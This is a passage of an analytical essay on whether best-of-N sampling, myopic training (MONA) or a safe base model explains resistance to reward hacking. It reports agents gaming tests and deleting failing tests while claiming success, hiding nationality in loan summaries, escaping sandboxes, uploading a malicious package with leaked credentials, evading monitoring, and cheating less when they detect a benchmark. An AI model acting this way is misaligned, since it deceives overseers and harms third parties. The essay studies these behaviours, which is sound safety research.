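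Two further theorems concern how capable a MONA agent can be. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the future reward under the best possible policy, the agent learns that policy. But when the reward is flawed, that policy may be a hack, and an overseer with perfect estimates of future reward would then teach the agent the hack one step at a time. So MONA's safety comes from both a short horizon and an overseer who approves only of what they understand and want.

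This also limits what the agent can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it. They think this limit is worth accepting only for much more capable systems, and don't recommend MONA for present ones.

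### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks.

In the first, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, then wrote code to pass those tests. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

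After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as input, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, and the code passed them all. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, it scored lower than the ordinary agent on the training reward but higher on held-out tests.

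In the second setting, loan approval, the model summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A monitor penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

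The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor, by varying the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with $61,468 of income and $61,113 of expenses, whom the data marked for acceptance, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical teacher who was English and marked for rejection, it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its score.

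A slanted summary might sway any reader, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this hack really takes two steps. They gave the summaries to a frozen copy of the original model, which training no longer changed. Early in training, the frozen copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack worked without coordination between the steps. Later the agent did better than the copy because it had learned both to write a code and to read it.

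The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the designers wanted only one box there. The camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

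Because this world is small, the researchers could compute the best behaviour for any optimization horizon from one step to the full 50. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could use a longer horizon before it started hacking. A designer would want a horizon shorter than the shortest hack, but usually won't know how long that hack is.

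The grid also provides the only exact hacking rates. Heath extracted them for *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) from data the MONA team released for a version with neural-network agents. The ordinary agent ended up hacking in 91.5% of episodes and behaving as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

A long horizon did not always lead to hacking. The team also built an auction game in which two agents could collude to keep prices low, and expected ordinary training to teach them to do so. The agents tried ways of colluding, such as encoding their price limits in their opening bids, but went back to bidding competitively, as agents trained with MONA did. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the training setup and call the result inconclusive.

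### Was the short-horizon agent optimized less?

These experiments were designed to compare two training methods. They would also have to hold the amount of optimization fixed to support the short-horizon explanation over the weak-selection one. In the language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues matched the rewards but not how far each agent moved from the starting model. They chose training settings that worked for both methods and did not tune those settings to equalize any particular quantity.

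The difference could be large, and it affects the step where the hack begins. In the loan task, the only reward for a summary under MONA was the monitor's penalty, which stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA agent therefore had almost no signal to learn from when writing summaries, and they may have been neutral mostly because training barely changed them. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training, which again suggests that the starting model mattered a lot.

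Something similar may have happened with the tests. The grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Ordinary training credited the test-writing step with both, while MONA credited it only with the grade for the tests. Unless the training algorithm rescaled the rewards, ordinary training put far more pressure on the agent to change how it wrote tests. Weak selection alone could therefore explain both results.

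Comparing the agents at equal KL divergence from the original model would help, for instance by using an early version of the ordinary agent and a late version of the MONA agent. If the ordinary agent still wrote much narrower tests, horizon would be the better explanation. In the transcripts, the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower after 300 to 400 steps, when both agents were writing better code, but this is only weak evidence without a measured KL divergence.

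The grid experiments are more convincing because they vary the horizon while keeping the strength of selection per move the same. The computed agent always takes the best action according to its objective. If it can move in four directions, it applies two bits of selection per move relative to random movement, whether the horizon is one step or fifty. Its behaviour still changes from intended to hacking as the horizon gets longer.

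In another grid experiment, the researchers used MONA to train a neural network that already hacked every time. The network stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed. If MONA were safe only because it changed the agent very little, the network would have kept hacking. So a short horizon can prevent a multi-step hack even under strong optimization, at least on a sixteen-square board with an overseer who knows the right behaviour.

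### Where the score comes from

Best-of-N on a single patch seems to meet MONA's conditions automatically, because there is no later step whose reward could influence the choice. But a scorer can still make the choice depend on later outcomes, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they changed how the loan agent got its approval.

In the original experiment, a model judged each summary by reading it. In the new version, a frozen model read the summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was as myopic as before, and the agent could not coordinate with its later self because the frozen model made the decision. Hacking returned anyway, as the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model. When the researchers swapped nationalities, the decisions changed.

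The same thing can happen without any training. Suppose an agent draws sixteen candidate commands at each step of a task and keeps the one that scores highest, a procedure called *stepwise selection*. A script might score each command by letting a copy of the agent finish the task from there and then running the tests. The score then depends on the rest of the task, even though the agent is choosing only one command, so a command that obtains server access gets a high score whenever the copy goes on to use that access to pass the tests.

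Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies their ranking to this agent.

| How a candidate command gets its score | What selection can favour |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this command | Only commands that would help the overseer, which is safe but very restrictive |
| The overseer predicts how useful the command will be if the agent carries on | Commands whose use the overseer can see, or mistakenly believes in |
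| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, estimates the result | Hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer does not |
| The overseer finishes the task and scores the result | Hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Anything that ordinary reinforcement learning would reward |

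The main experiments used the second method. The frozen model is an example of the fourth, with a model standing in for the overseer. The prediction market is a less obvious danger because traders might notice the slant in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

Whether best-of-N is short-sighted in MONA's sense therefore depends on the scorer. It is short-sighted if the scorer is a person who reads four replies and picks one, or a reward model that imitates such people, as long as they judged the replies without seeing what came of them. A step-by-step scorer trained on how often each step led to a correct final answer doesn't qualify, because it has learned from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out approval based on outcomes. The robot arm of Khattar and colleagues also has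 an outcome-based score, since a simulator predicts the result of each movement, although it looks only five steps ahead.

Running the tests on a patch also shows a consequence of the patch, but an immediate one, and MONA permits immediate rewards. Someone replying below Farquhar and colleagues' post even recommended showing the overseer the direct result of each action, to avoid silly mistakes such as approving a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table.

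The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. *Whole-trajectory selection*, which picks among complete runs, makes a single choice, so it is formally as short-sighted as picking a patch. But one run can contain both halves of the server hack, and a very capable model might fit a dangerous plan into one long patch. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size that could do unacceptable harm, and note that this could be a severe restriction for a very capable system.

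The short-horizon explanation applies only to best-of-N sampling in which a fixed scorer chooses among small outputs without observing their consequences. That usually includes choosing a chatbot's reply, but it excludes choosing among an agent's completed runs.

### A short-sighted selector and a far-sighted model

Selecting over a short horizon doesn't make the model itself short-sighted. MONA changes a model's weights, so it can affect what the model tends to aim for. Best-of-N leaves the weights unchanged, so picking among drafts won't give the model long-term aims or remove any it already has from training. A model that aimed to leave a back door in a company's software could put one in all sixteen patches, and the programmer would get a back door whichever patch was selected.

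Best-of-N also selects on the score alone, regardless of why a draft scores well. If patches with a back door happen to pass more tests, perhaps because the model writes them more carefully, best-of-N will return them more often, up to the ratio cap. The back door's later use doesn't affect the score, but the model might have written the patch to make that use possible.

A similar worry about MONA goes back to Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). As Farquhar and colleagues present it, Ngo's concern is that a model may learn to optimize in context, pursuing goals through its own reasoning while it works, whatever horizon its training used. A model that developers have given a lasting character might likewise carry out hacks that its training never directly encouraged. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that thinks about its goals and how it was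 built, then takes a single step that commits its future selves to those goals. Its goals could differ from the reward, since models don't always learn the goal the reward was supposed to teach.

This objection has some force because a model can't reliably win the approval of an overseer who cares about the long run without understanding long-run consequences, or at least what the overseer believes about them. Myopic training with such an overseer therefore builds the knowledge that a far-sighted schemer would need, though it doesn't reward scheming.

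Farquhar and colleagues mostly accept the point. They reply that reinforcement learning gives the agent no incentive to bind its future selves in this way, but concede that agents that do well in training could also be the kind that think this is a good idea. They don't think this has to happen, and they expect training methods to allow finer control over how an AI system relates to its future selves than anyone has over people. That expectation depends on future research. The reply is even weaker for best-of-N, because selection doesn't let the developer shape that relationship. A developer who worries about the model's aims has to address them in training.

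### Hacks that pay at once

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that MONA does nothing about single-step hacks. In the programming task, their agent sometimes wrote a function that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer from a long list of special cases. This needs no preparation in the first step, so a short horizon doesn't discourage it. It didn't become dominant in training because the reward penalized long code. Rewriting the test file in a single patch and flattering the user in a chatbot reply are also single-step hacks.

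They still count it as progress if only single-step hacks remain. A single action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and is less likely to lead to a situation no overseer has seen before. Designers can also keep each step small enough to limit the damage. They expect single-step hacking to result mostly in useless behaviour. That seems right for a function full of special cases, but less so for a patch that deletes a production database.

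Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show how persistent such hacks can be. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles, into text for language models to play. In one puzzle, a boat should complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the puzzle, repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow. They then trained smaller Qwen models using the points as the reward. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into the same loop, earning about 22 points on the reward they could see and close to 0 on the hidden measure of real progress.

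The loop earns reward within two moves, so shortening the horizon to a few steps would not have prevented it and might even have made things worse. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that completing laps can earn about 50 points on the visible reward, more than twice what the loop earns, so an agent that optimized the whole episode well would have raced properly. These agents trained on whole episodes, but they found the loop so early that they never tried a full lap.

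Çağatan and Zhao also tried an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, in two other puzzles, and it changed nothing. The algorithm compares actions taken from the same position to determine which ones helped the episode as a whole, which gives each step a more precise share of the long-run reward. This experiment doesn't test MONA, because MONA withholds the long-run reward from each step altogether.

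Heath comes closer to a replication. Besides extracting the released results, Heath reran the computed version of the camera grid and replaced the ideal overseer with simple classifiers, which learned from sample episodes to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to a hack. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath trained the new agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so weak optimization could explain why this one never did. The classifiers had also learned from how episodes turned out, which puts them towards the riskier end of the approval table, and longer training might have brought the hacking back.

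## The case that the safety comes from the base model

The third explanation is that best-of-N is safe when the model it draws from is safe, and that the selection step contributes little. The ratio cap keeps the returned output close to the base distribution, which helps only if the base distribution is itself safe. In Carey's games, the agents that imitated human players without any selection also avoided the hacks, which supports this explanation.

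### A few bits on top of many

The log2 N figure measures selection relative to the model, but a capable model's single answer is already far more selected than random text. Suppose a patch is 300 characters long and each character is one of the 96 on a keyboard. Of the roughly 2^1,975 possible strings, suppose 2^500 fix the bug, since names, comments and layout can vary. Random typing would then produce a working patch with probability 2^−1,475. If the model produces one in half of its attempts, a single answer represents well over 1,400 bits of optimization relative to random typing, and best-of-64 adds at most six more.

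Most of those bits went into things like correct syntax, so the total is a poor measure of danger. But a habit of rewriting the test file whenever a bug is hard could account for a few dozen of them, whereas best-of-64 applies at most six bits of selection.

### What selection leaves unchanged

Best-of-N selects outputs only by their scores, so among outputs with the same score, hacks are as common after selection as before it. If 30% of the base model's full-mark patches are hacks, then 30% of the full-mark patches that best-of-N returns are hacks, for any N. A larger N only makes it more likely that the selected patch has full marks. As N grows, the hack rate approaches the share of hacks among the model's top-scoring outputs, which depends only on the model and the scorer.

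This is a precise version of davidad's remark that filtering preserves correlations. It is less useful as an argument against reinforcement learning, because the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also reweights outputs by score alone, which preserves the same shares. Real training departs from that solution, and a network rewarded for one hack may start producing similar ones, including some that score no better than honest work. Either way, preserving the model's correlations helps only if they were good to begin with.

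In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models each attempt 23 hacking challenges, in which the model must find a secret string called a flag, and audited every run. Under the ordinary prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Cheating runs made up 37.1% of the passes. A filter that kept only passing runs would therefore have raised the cheating rate by about an eighth, so nearly all of the cheating was there before any selection. These figures are averages, though, and on a challenge that a model could pass only by cheating, every run the filter kept would be a cheating run.

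### Jermyn's argument

Adam Jermyn made the case against relying on selection in the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The post is about quantilizers, but Jermyn's simple way to build one, drawing many outputs and returning the best, is best-of-N sampling.

Jermyn argues that a quantilizer needs a base distribution that people could sample many times without ever getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write one down. The natural substitute is a model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. Even this is not secure, because a bad person who believes they are good also fits the prompt.

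A single draw from this model is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Asking for an "extremely capable" person improves the results but also makes harm more likely. Jermyn's example is a biologist whose very beneficial technology happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

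Drawing many samples and keeping the highest-scoring one goes further in the same direction. The chosen text might be what the same extremely capable biologist would write on the best day of their career, or what a biologist more brilliant than any now alive would write. It might also come from the model simulating a deceptive AI that is posing as a brilliant and kindly biologist. The higher a sample scores and the rarer it is, the less we can trust it on the basis of how ordinary people behave.

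The last premise is that strong selection takes a lot of compute. Ten bits of selection take about a thousand draws, and twenty bits take about a million. Jermyn thought that larger models trained for longer would reach the same performance with less compute. On this argument, quantilizing doesn't make a generative model much more useful for safety, because it adds danger along with power and uses compute inefficiently.

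Let g be the probability that one draw is a breakthrough and d the probability that it comes from a deceptive author, and suppose the scorer gives both high scores. A user needs about 1/g draws to expect one breakthrough, and a pool of that size contains d/g deceptive texts on average. If g is one in a thousand and d is one in a million, the chance that the pool contains a deceptive text is about 0.1%. If both are one in a thousand, the chance is 63%. For a given level of performance, then, the danger depends on d/g, which is a property of the base model, and not separately on N.

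Jermyn doesn't estimate either number, and deceptive authors are a serious worry only if they are not much rarer than brilliant ones. The calculation also suggests that a better model can be safer. If training raises g to one in ten and leaves d at one in a million, ten draws are enough, and only one pool in 100,000 contains a deceptive text. But d may well rise along with g, as it does in Jermyn's example of prompting for extreme capability.

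One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems not built on a generative model, rather than to make generative models safer. This was supposed to hold when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than the chance that the training distribution was unsafe from the start. This seems a fair defence of quantilizers, which Taylor proposed as an alternative to maximizers. The commenter also concedes most of the third explanation by assuming a safe base.

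### When 1% of attempts contain a hack

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts contain a hack that the scorer prefers to every honest answer. Best-of-64 then returns a hack whenever any of the 64 attempts contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. The table shows this probability for other base rates under the same assumption.

| Hack rate of a single attempt | Best-of-4 (2 bits) | Best-of-64 (6 bits) |
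|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 47% |
| 20% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Best-of-4 with the worst model is riskier than best-of-64 with the middle one, although it applies a third as many bits of selection. A single unselected answer from the worst model is more likely to be a hack than the best of 2,000 answers from the safest model.

A hacking rate of 20% is realistic for some tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's published tests, gives results for coding problems that a model can pass only by hacking. Claude Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked on 45.0%, or 37.5% when discouraged.

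### The base model in 2026

Taylor and Jermyn had in mind a base distribution of human behaviour, or a model of it. A programmer who runs best-of-16 in 2026 samples from a model that its developer has already trained heavily by reinforcement learning, often on coding tasks scored by tests. The cap of 16 is relative to that model, so if the training made test tampering a thousand times as common as it is among human programmers, best-of-16 can multiply that higher rate by up to 16. The programmer's scorer may also have the same weaknesses as the scorer used in training, in which case the hacks the model learned are the outputs most likely to be selected.

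Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how much harm can occur without selection. In each, a Claude model broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email service to register an account on PyPI (the public repository for Python software) and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Nobody had drawn several runs and kept the best, so there were zero bits of selection. The models did work in a feedback loop for 10 to 34 hours, so someone who favours the short-horizon explanation can attribute the harm to the loop. The incidents also limit the weak-selection explanation, because even if selection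 raises the probability of harmful behaviour only by a small multiple, the result is still dangerous when the model was dangerous to begin with.

Anthropic also reran the models from intermediate points in these incidents, which is a direct way to examine a base distribution. An internal research model had called off its attack when it identified the target as real. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. A scorer that counted captured flags could have selected against the run in which the model stopped.

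The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and that it usually worked around a restriction when it could have stopped.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make the base model worse, and the content of the training seems to matter more than the amount. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, it found examples in reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced them. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer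 Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

A model's behavior can change as much from one version to the next as light selection could change it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was less inclined to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The older model's rate is about 12.6 times as high, and best-of-13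 could multiply a rate by at most 13. That cap overstates the effect when rates are this high, so reaching 39% would take 16 draws from a 3.1% model, even with a scorer that always preferred the offending run.

### Measured hack rates

The sandbox figures are shares of scenarios, but the best-of-N formula needs the hack rate per attempt on a single task. Suppose the hack rate averages 4% across 25 scenarios. If it is 4% in every scenario, best-of-16 can raise the average to 48%. If the model always hacks in one scenario and never in the other 24, best-of-16 leaves the average at 4%, because the attempts within each scenario either all hack or all don't.

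Some recent tests do count individual runs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

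| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If the cheating rate were the same in every scenario, GPT-6.2 Astra would need more than 120 draws, and a scorer that always preferred cheating, to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash does in a single run. The choice of model therefore matters more here than the choice between one draw and sixteen.

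The UK's AI Security Institute also counted the runs in which models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The institute attributed the cheating largely to the particular techniques used to train each model, including alignment training, and not just to capability, which is close to the third explanation.

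Figures from real use are rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of sessions, the agent severely misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it severely evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a failing test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. If a scorer relied on the agents' own summaries and always preferred false ones, best-of-16 would raise a 2% rate to 28%.

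All these rates depend on the task and the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates this well because it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model averaged about 10% on a set of honeypots, which are tasks that offer a tempting shortcut.

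| Test of Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Weakened sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios |
| Gray Swan's ordinary tasks | 4.1% of runs |
| peralice's set of honeypots | about 10% of runs |
| One honeypot on which the model often cheats | 34% of runs |
| The same honeypot, with a line saying that it is part of a benchmark | 7% of runs |

The 10% average came almost entirely from two environments, and rates were near zero in most of the others. This resembles the uneven case above, where extra samples change little on most tasks and the model hacks on a few tasks regardless of N.

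The last two rows are more troubling. One added sentence cut the cheating rate by a factor of almost five, whereas the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. A model that cheats less when it detects that it is being tested will look safer in tests than it is in use. peralice describes the result as tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

Prompts can also make the base model cheat less. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest warning against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. That is about a factor of four, which is also the most that best-of-4 can increase the rate over a single draw. But the warning increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

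### What the other two explanations need to add

The weak-selection explanation is consistent with all of this, because its bound is N times the base rate. The base model sets the starting level of risk, and the bound limits how much best-of-N sampling adds to it. The comparison with reinforcement learning also still holds, because further training of the same model has no such bound.

To claim on this basis that best-of-N is safe, they need a measured upper limit on the base rate, which takes many runs to establish. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. Keeping the risk from best-of-64 under 1% requires a p of at most one in 6,400, so a tester would need about 19,200 clean runs. Best-of-4 would require about 1,200. The UK institute's 475 runs of GPT-5.4 would have been too few for either, even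 if every one had been clean. The tester also needs a test set that resembles the real tasks and some reason to think that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

Someone who favours the short-horizon explanation can agree that picking among drafts doesn't remove a model's bad habits, but they still need to show that earlier training on long tasks hasn't already taught the model multi-step hacks. Mythos 5's route to PyPI suggests that we can't assume this, because it included getting an email address, which was useful only for later steps.

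The short-horizon explanation, unlike the weak-selection one, includes an overseer who judges each step. Suppose 30% of the commands an agent proposes at some step are harmful and the overseer recognizes them. With one draw, the only command available is harmful 30% of the time. With four independent draws, all four are harmful only 0.8% of the time, so stepwise selection makes an unsafe base model safer, and more draws help. If the overseer mistakes the harmful commands for the best ones, four draws raise the risk from 30% to 76%.

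## Does hacking grow with N when a single response is judged?

A chatbot that drafts N replies and returns the highest-scoring one has a horizon of one reply, whether N is 4 or 4,000. If a short horizon were enough for safety, the true quality of the returned reply should not fall as N rises. If the safety comes from weak selection, a small N should do little harm and a large N might do a lot. Several groups have tested versions of this, mostly out of concern for answer quality, so a "hack" in their results is usually a bad answer that scores well.

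### The first overoptimization curves

True quality is expensive to measure because it requires human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimized answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization got stronger, the gold score rose and then fell.

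They fitted a curve for each method, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and R for the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own α and β.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. For example, if the gold score peaked at N = 16, it would fall back to the level of a single draw at an N of about 4,200. Between those two values, increasing N makes answers worse, but they are still better than a single draw. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its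 peak.

The position of the peak depended on the proxy, since α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and much less on the model that wrote the answers. Larger models wrote better answers and gained less from selection, but the peak came at about the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

The gold score rose and fell more slowly with KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N. This isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning is safer, because KL divergence is not a fair basis for comparing the two. Best-of-N changes the distribution only by favouring higher scores, while training also changes the model in ways unrelated to the score. For example, if a model used to write "big" and "large" equally often and now always writes "big", each such choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten of them in an answer add 6.9 nats, more than the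 KL divergence of best-of-1,000, without changing the quality.

Comparing the methods at equal proxy scores avoids this problem, and Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores for both when they did so. This counts against the view that best-of-N is safer in itself. It fits Erik Jenner's suspicion that filtering seems safe because people rarely filter hard enough to match training. Adding a KL penalty during training raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

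*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted GPT-4's judgments of quality, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often took the scorer as given and did not examine how much divergence its training data could support.

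### The winner's curse

In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea, known as the winner's curse, to best-of-N. A draft can rank first because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and a larger pool contains more badly overrated drafts.

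Their toy example can be solved exactly. Rank each output by the share u of base outputs that it outscores, and let its true quality be proportional to u^12·(1 − u). Quality then rises with the proxy score up to the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The average quality of the best of N draws is proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)). On a scale where the best possible output has quality 1, this gives:

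| N | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.37 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

The decline begins at N = 13, but best-of-N does worse than a single draw only when N exceeds 156.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as N grows, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. So a decline is not inevitable, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

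The theorem also seems too general, because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. If quality at rank u is u^10 − u^1,000 + u^100,000, the average under best-of-N is N/(N + 10) − N/(N + 1,000) + N/(N + 100,000). That average rises to 0.82 at N = 100, falls to 0.18 at N = 10,000, and then climbs towards 1. The average is guaranteed to have a single turning point if quality rises and then falls with rank, as in the toy example, which may be the usual case.

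Khalaf and colleagues propose to "hedge" against the curse by stopping at the point where stronger selection no longer helps. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that point from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It can tune N, or the temperature in soft best-of-N, which controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. It can also tune Best-of-Poisson, a new method that draws a random number of samples (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and keeps the best. Its weakness is that somebody must supply true scores at least once, perhaps from a better but more expensive judge.

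When proxy scores are spread evenly, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of that of the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same average proxy score. In that case, sampling is almost equivalent to ideal training. However, evenly spread scores have no rare extremes, where the ratio cap makes the biggest difference.

In the first of two experiments on language models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers treated a reward model's scores as true quality and made a proxy that matched those scores except near the top, where it reversed the order. The true quality of the selected summary rose and then fell as N went from 1 to 1,000. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% once N reached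 roughly 50.

The second experiment was more realistic. A Pythia model of the same size wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold standard's preference labels. In half of these datasets, they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Hacking was worse with noisy labels and with less data. Some proxies were so poor that true quality fell from the first extra sample, so the best choice was N = 1. In a few runs, quality stayed flat or fell over small and medium pools, then rose in large ones.

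### Coverage and the quality of the scorer

A larger pool helps only if the base model sometimes produces good answers. Huang and colleagues measure this with the *coverage coefficient*, which is how many times more likely a good policy is than the base model to produce a given output, averaged over the good policy's outputs. If one in twenty of the base model's answers is correct and the good policy picks evenly among the correct ones, the coefficient is 20. A high coefficient means good answers are rare and the pool has to be large.

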